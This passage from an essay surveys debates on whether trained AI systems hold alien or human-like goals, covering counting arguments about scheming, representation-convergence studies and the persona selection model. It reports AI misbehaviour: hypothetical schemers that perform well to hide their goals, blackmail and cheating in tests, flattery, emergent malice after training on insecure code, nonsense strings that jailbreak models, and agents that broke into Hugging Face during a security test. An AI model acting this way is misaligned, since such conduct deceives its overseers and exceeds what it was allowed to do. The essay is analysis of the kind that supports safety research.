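Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, sees an important difference between overfitting and scheming. A network that has only memorized 992 sums fails on a new one. A capable schemer gets the new one right whatever its goal, because right answers are the best way to achieve that goal later. Good performance therefore rules out nearly all the bad functions in the addition example but hardly any of the goals a schemer might have. Byrnes uses a dictionary to illustrate how many such goals there are. An AI could want aardvarks, abacuses, and so on for many pages, and helpfulness is only one entry.

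He also points out a weakness in the comparison with creationism. Natural selection can find a working protein because broken ones don't do the job, but a schemer does the job well until it has a chance to do something else.

Byrnes assumes an AI that can already deceive people effectively. He accepts that counting is evidence against this ability, since a network with random settings can't deceive anyone, and that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story. But he thinks an AI powerful enough to worry about will have the ability anyway. He would agree that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if there were some other reason to think such scheming wasn't a realistic possibility. So on his view, the count matters only if there are other grounds for thinking that training could produce a capable schemer.

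Zack M. Davis, who wrote the wiki entry about "a random alien or AI", gave the essay a grudging +9 in a LessWrong review, then lowered the score to +1 after reading Byrnes. Davis still asked what counting adds once you weight the possibilities by simplicity. If you flip a biased coin 1,000 times and get 600 heads, almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong, but you can be very confident that it is close to 0.6. Another commenter said that you can multiply the number of possibilities by their probabilities, and that under any reasonable weighting most of the goals that fit the training data are still not the ones we want. Davis asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out image recognition and chatbots, which also work only because training usually finds a good solution among countless bad ones.

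Davis also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. Byrnes correctly answered that an AI like this is nowhere near able to scheme, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable one would. But it illustrates well that counting possible goals leaves out the effect of training data. The AI could have learned an astronomical number of strange goals in either version of the game, and a small change in the data determined whether it learned the intended one.

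The 2008 warning still holds, because a single strange mind is enough to refute a claim about all minds. But even if most possible minds are alien, it doesn't follow that AI will be. Anyone who predicts that AI will be alien, or that it will be human-like, has to argue from what training selects, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they say that many different motives would look the same in training.

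## How human-like are the AIs that training produces?

Researchers can study the kinds of minds that training tends to produce, even though they can't survey every possible mind. Quintin Pope, who later co-wrote the essay on counting arguments, took this approach in March 2023, a month after Yudkowsky described his giant sphere of minds on the Bankless podcast. Pope called the image extremely misleading. He thinks the minds that people could build in the near future fill a thin, compact part of the space that is closer to humans than the sphere suggests.

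### Forty numbers out of thirty million

Pope pictures buildable minds as a sparse hairball of thin strands, with vast empty space between them. He argues that real data in spaces with many dimensions nearly always take up almost none of the volume, like a wire hanging in a room. You need three numbers to give a fly's position in the room, but only one if the fly is walking along the wire, its distance from the end. The wire therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one, although the room has three dimensions.

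Pope's example is a network that classifies photographs. It has nearly 30 million adjustable numbers, so each possible setting is a point in a space with nearly 30 million dimensions. Researchers trained it by adjusting only 40 numbers, each of which shifts the millions of others together in a fixed pattern. Every network they could reach this way lies on a surface with at most 40 dimensions. Pope grants that ordinary training is much less restricted, but he expects its results to fill only a tiny part of the space too.

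The researchers found their 40 patterns by first observing ordinary training of the same network. Their result is therefore good evidence that training follows a narrow path, but weaker evidence that different methods end up in the same region. Even a thin region can stretch far across the space of possible minds, so it needn't be close to ours.

Pope therefore needs other reasons to expect human-like AI, and he gives two. One is that few learning methods work well. AI researchers tried many, and the best they found was training a network mostly on prediction, then adding a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. Pope thinks the brain learns in much the same way, although most of these researchers weren't trying to copy it. The other is that AIs learn mostly from human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. He even expects human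 minds to be spread widely among future minds, because people's lives differ more than AIs' training data.

### The jungle and the upvote

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, keeps the idea that the space of possible minds is vast. His November 2025 post *The space of minds* describes all animal intelligence as a single point in that space, or a little cloud, and places language models elsewhere in it because different pressures shaped them.

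Animals have to keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world, and natural selection gave them fear, anger and a drive for status and reproduction. Social animals also devote much of their thinking to working out what others think, making friends and forming coalitions. Curiosity and play help animals learn about the world. A language model gets most of its training from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to guess what a task is testing and collect the reward, and companies choose between versions partly by how many people keep using them, which favours flattery. An animal that fails at one important task may die, so it needs to be reasonably good at everything. A language model doesn't face that threat, so it can be brilliant at programming and still miscount the letters in "strawberry".

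The lists differ most in what a mind has to do to survive, and Karpathy considers this more important than the difference between brain tissue and computer chips. But because models learn to imitate human text, a model that has never been in danger still learns how frightened people talk and how they plot against their rivals. Karpathy accepts this, and calls our first contact with non-animal intelligence "muddled" for that reason. Models also flatter as people do, although they learned it from user ratings rather than from living with others.

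Pope and Karpathy could both be right, because an AI can be human-like in some ways and not in others. It might behave like a person, work out its answers the way a person does, or want what a person would want when its circumstances change. Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice, for example, was human-like only as behavior.

### Inside the network

Pope pointed out that researchers could already stitch together parts of separately trained networks, which suggests that the networks work similarly inside. Researchers have since tested this much more thoroughly. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even between a network trained on pictures and one trained on text, because both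 model the same world.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Common similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated networks. This error grows roughly as *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of values a network uses to represent each input and *n* is the number of inputs in the test. Bigger networks usually use more values, so they score as more alike even if they aren't. Researchers also often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of another, which raises the scores of deep networks because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

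To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that one network's representation of a dog might be paired with another's representation of a bridge. They then counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. The trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared, but the networks still had many of the same neighbours for each input. If one network puts dogs near wolves, others tend to do so too, though the distance may differ. The overlap expected by chance is small and doesn't depend on network size. With 1,001 inputs and ten neighbours for each, two unrelated networks would share about 1 percent of their neighbours.

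So whether networks converge depends on which standard of similarity you use. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange these standards in a single mathematical structure and show that studies can disagree because they test different ones. They also find that the training procedure and objective determine which standards separately trained models reliably meet. This gives some support to Karpathy, who expects different objectives to produce different minds.

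Even models that represent a question similarly may answer it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple test could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, the average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The late layers may differ partly because each model is preparing output in its own vocabulary. In another comparison, networks with random settings scored 0.864 with each other, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the early similarity therefore comes from how engineers design networks, before the networks have learned anything from people.

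Neuroscientists compare models with brains by recording people's brain activity as they listen to a story, then checking how well a model's representations of the words predict the recordings. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, found that models trained on entirely different languages developed similar representations. They then mapped these representations to the brain activity of people who heard a story in English, Chinese or French, and found that the mapping for one language also predicted activity in people who heard the same story in another. The order of processing seems similar too. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) matched the sequence of layers in nine models to the sequence of activity in a listener's brain.

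It isn't clear whether language models become more brain-like as they grow. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. But *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters already predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. These studies are good evidence that models and people organise the meanings of words in related ways. They don't measure goals, and a model can predict brain activity without doing the same computation as the brain.

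A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the answer, another works out that the last digit is 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain sums from human text, but had found its own way of doing them. People also misdescribe how they reach their answers, so the mismatch isn't alien in itself, but it is a good reason not to treat a human-sounding explanation as evidence of a human method.

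### A character called the Assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, makes the fullest case that training produces human-like AIs. It argues that a language model is like an author who can write many characters. The model learns to do this in pre-training, when it predicts huge amounts of mostly human text. To continue a story about a jealous colleague, for example, it has to model what he wants and believes. Post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant, then selects and refines one of these characters, or personas, called the Assistant. When you talk to a chatbot, you are mostly talking to that character.

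The theory explains some odd behaviour. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips". Its training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but AIs learn from human text, and people have written a lot about AIs that want to make paperclips, the standard example of an alien goal.

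Marks and colleagues also use the theory to explain a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to answer simple programming requests with insecure code also expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. According to the persona theory, training makes the model more like the sort of character who would write such code. A malicious character is more likely to do so than a competent, ethical assistant, so the model becomes more malicious in general. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same training no longer has this effect, because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code when asked. Similarly, praising a child for bullying has a different effect from praising him for playing a bully in a school play.

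This is evidence about motives as well as behaviour, because it shows how a narrow lesson carries over to new situations. The model made the kind of inference about character that a human reader would make. But we can't tell from what it wrote about taking over the world whether it would try.

Evidence from inside the network supports the theory too. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that they could turn up to strengthen this kind of misbehaviour or down to suppress it. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotes from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found that models represent the Assistant near helpful human professionals, on a scale that exists before post-training. So the model uses some of the same internal representations for the Assistant as for its other characters. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may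 be skewed, because the representations a model reuses from pre-training may be the easiest for researchers to understand.

They recommend reasoning about the Assistant as you would about a person, even if you shouldn't reason that way about the network that produces it. For example, suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its instructions secret. It could train the chatbot to say that it has no instructions, or that it can't reveal them. The first answer is a lie, so the theory predicts that rewarding that answer would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

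Some mistakes models make don't look human. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of apparent nonsense can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues explain such mistakes by comparing the model to an author who lacks the skill to write a human-like character properly. This is plausible when a model miscounts the letters in a word, but if every inhuman behaviour can be explained this way, no behaviour could be evidence against the theory that the character is human-like.

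Whether the network has aims of its own is an open question. Some people picture it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the network could drop the Assistant character and pursue goals that nobody understands. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters cares about that.

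One experiment counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message, in which a coin toss would decide whether its next task was to work out a dice probability (heads) or write a script to poison a city's water supply (tails). The message stopped just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. In many variants of the test, the network before post-training usually gave the two results about even odds. Claude was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over to other characters. Neither explanation requires an alien goal, since most people would also prefer the dice problem.

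### Are the failures alien?

In a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list real incidents that they say fit a theory of "alien drives". These include blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that all of this is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They argue that the book offers no real evidence that current methods produce alien preferences.

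S.K.'s LessWrong reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, gives a stranger example. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit. Claude models seemed to share the obsession, which S.K. says people struggle to explain. S.K. also argues that almost no human told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims would become MechaHitler.

The content of these examples is still quite human. Mystics like spirals, and Mecha-Hitler is a villain in an old video game. The system's ability to switch so easily between so many characters looks more alien than any one of them, since a few lines of instructions don't normally turn a person into someone else.

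Barnett and colleagues also argue that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that weren't in the training data, yet rarely catch them plotting to kill everyone. You would want specific evidence before believing that a colleague who brought cookies to the office was planning to poison you. S.K. answers that no known AI could take over or survive without humans, so it would gain nothing by trying. That is a fair reason not to be very reassured by good behaviour today. But if we can infer so little from today's behaviour about what a powerful AI would want, the list of incidents is also weak evidence for alien drives.

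The dispute is partly about how closely training controls what an AI wants. Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection can change only genes, which hold none of what a person learns, while gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter in a network. They think gradient descent is more like a child's upbringing, because someone raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

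One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that engineers can adjust those numbers only through a simple score and a rule for improving it, both of which could fit in DNA, and that companies choose the score largely by trial and error. The commenter is right that being able to adjust every number doesn't mean knowing what to set it to. But the reply leaves out the training data, which contain far more information about human values than a score does.

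### After imitation

Pope's premise about human data is weaker now than it was in 2023. Companies have since trained models to reason at length by rewarding success on hard problems, and Marks and colleagues say post-training grew substantially in 2025. Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples. Networks that started from random settings learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing human games.

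Today's language models still start with human text, so how human-like they are depends partly on how much later training changes them. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Language models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in their pre-training data, which suggests that later training mostly draws out abilities they already have. But small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seem to have gained new ones. Some of the reasoning that later training produces is hard to recognise as human. In transcripts that OpenAI published in 2025, a model considering whether to cheat on a task kept repeating "they parted illusions".

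Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona theory didn't become a worse guide during 2025, but they didn't measure this. They think it could become much less useful as post-training grows, especially if AIs learn to do things no human character does, such as directly running hundreds of factories at once.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, is less confident that human-like training data will keep an AI's values human. He writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed", by repeating a simple optimization step with an enormous amount of computing power. The result can simulate parts of human behaviour, but nobody can fully describe how it works. He argues that because this process is so different from the one that made us, we can't assume an AI will hold human principles or apply them to new situations as a person would.

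His example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that violated the spirit of the values they had learned elsewhere. The incident is more direct evidence about motives under new conditions than a friendly conversation, because it shows that a value failed to carry over. It doesn't show that an alien goal replaced that value, and people also follow one rule while breaking the spirit of others.

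Pachocki thinks that choosing a good persona helps, but that enough further training can undo it. A model rewarded for achieving very hard objectives can learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts to fit the goal. He says this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. This is a serious objection to relying on the Assistant's good character, although people also often bend their principles to get what they want.
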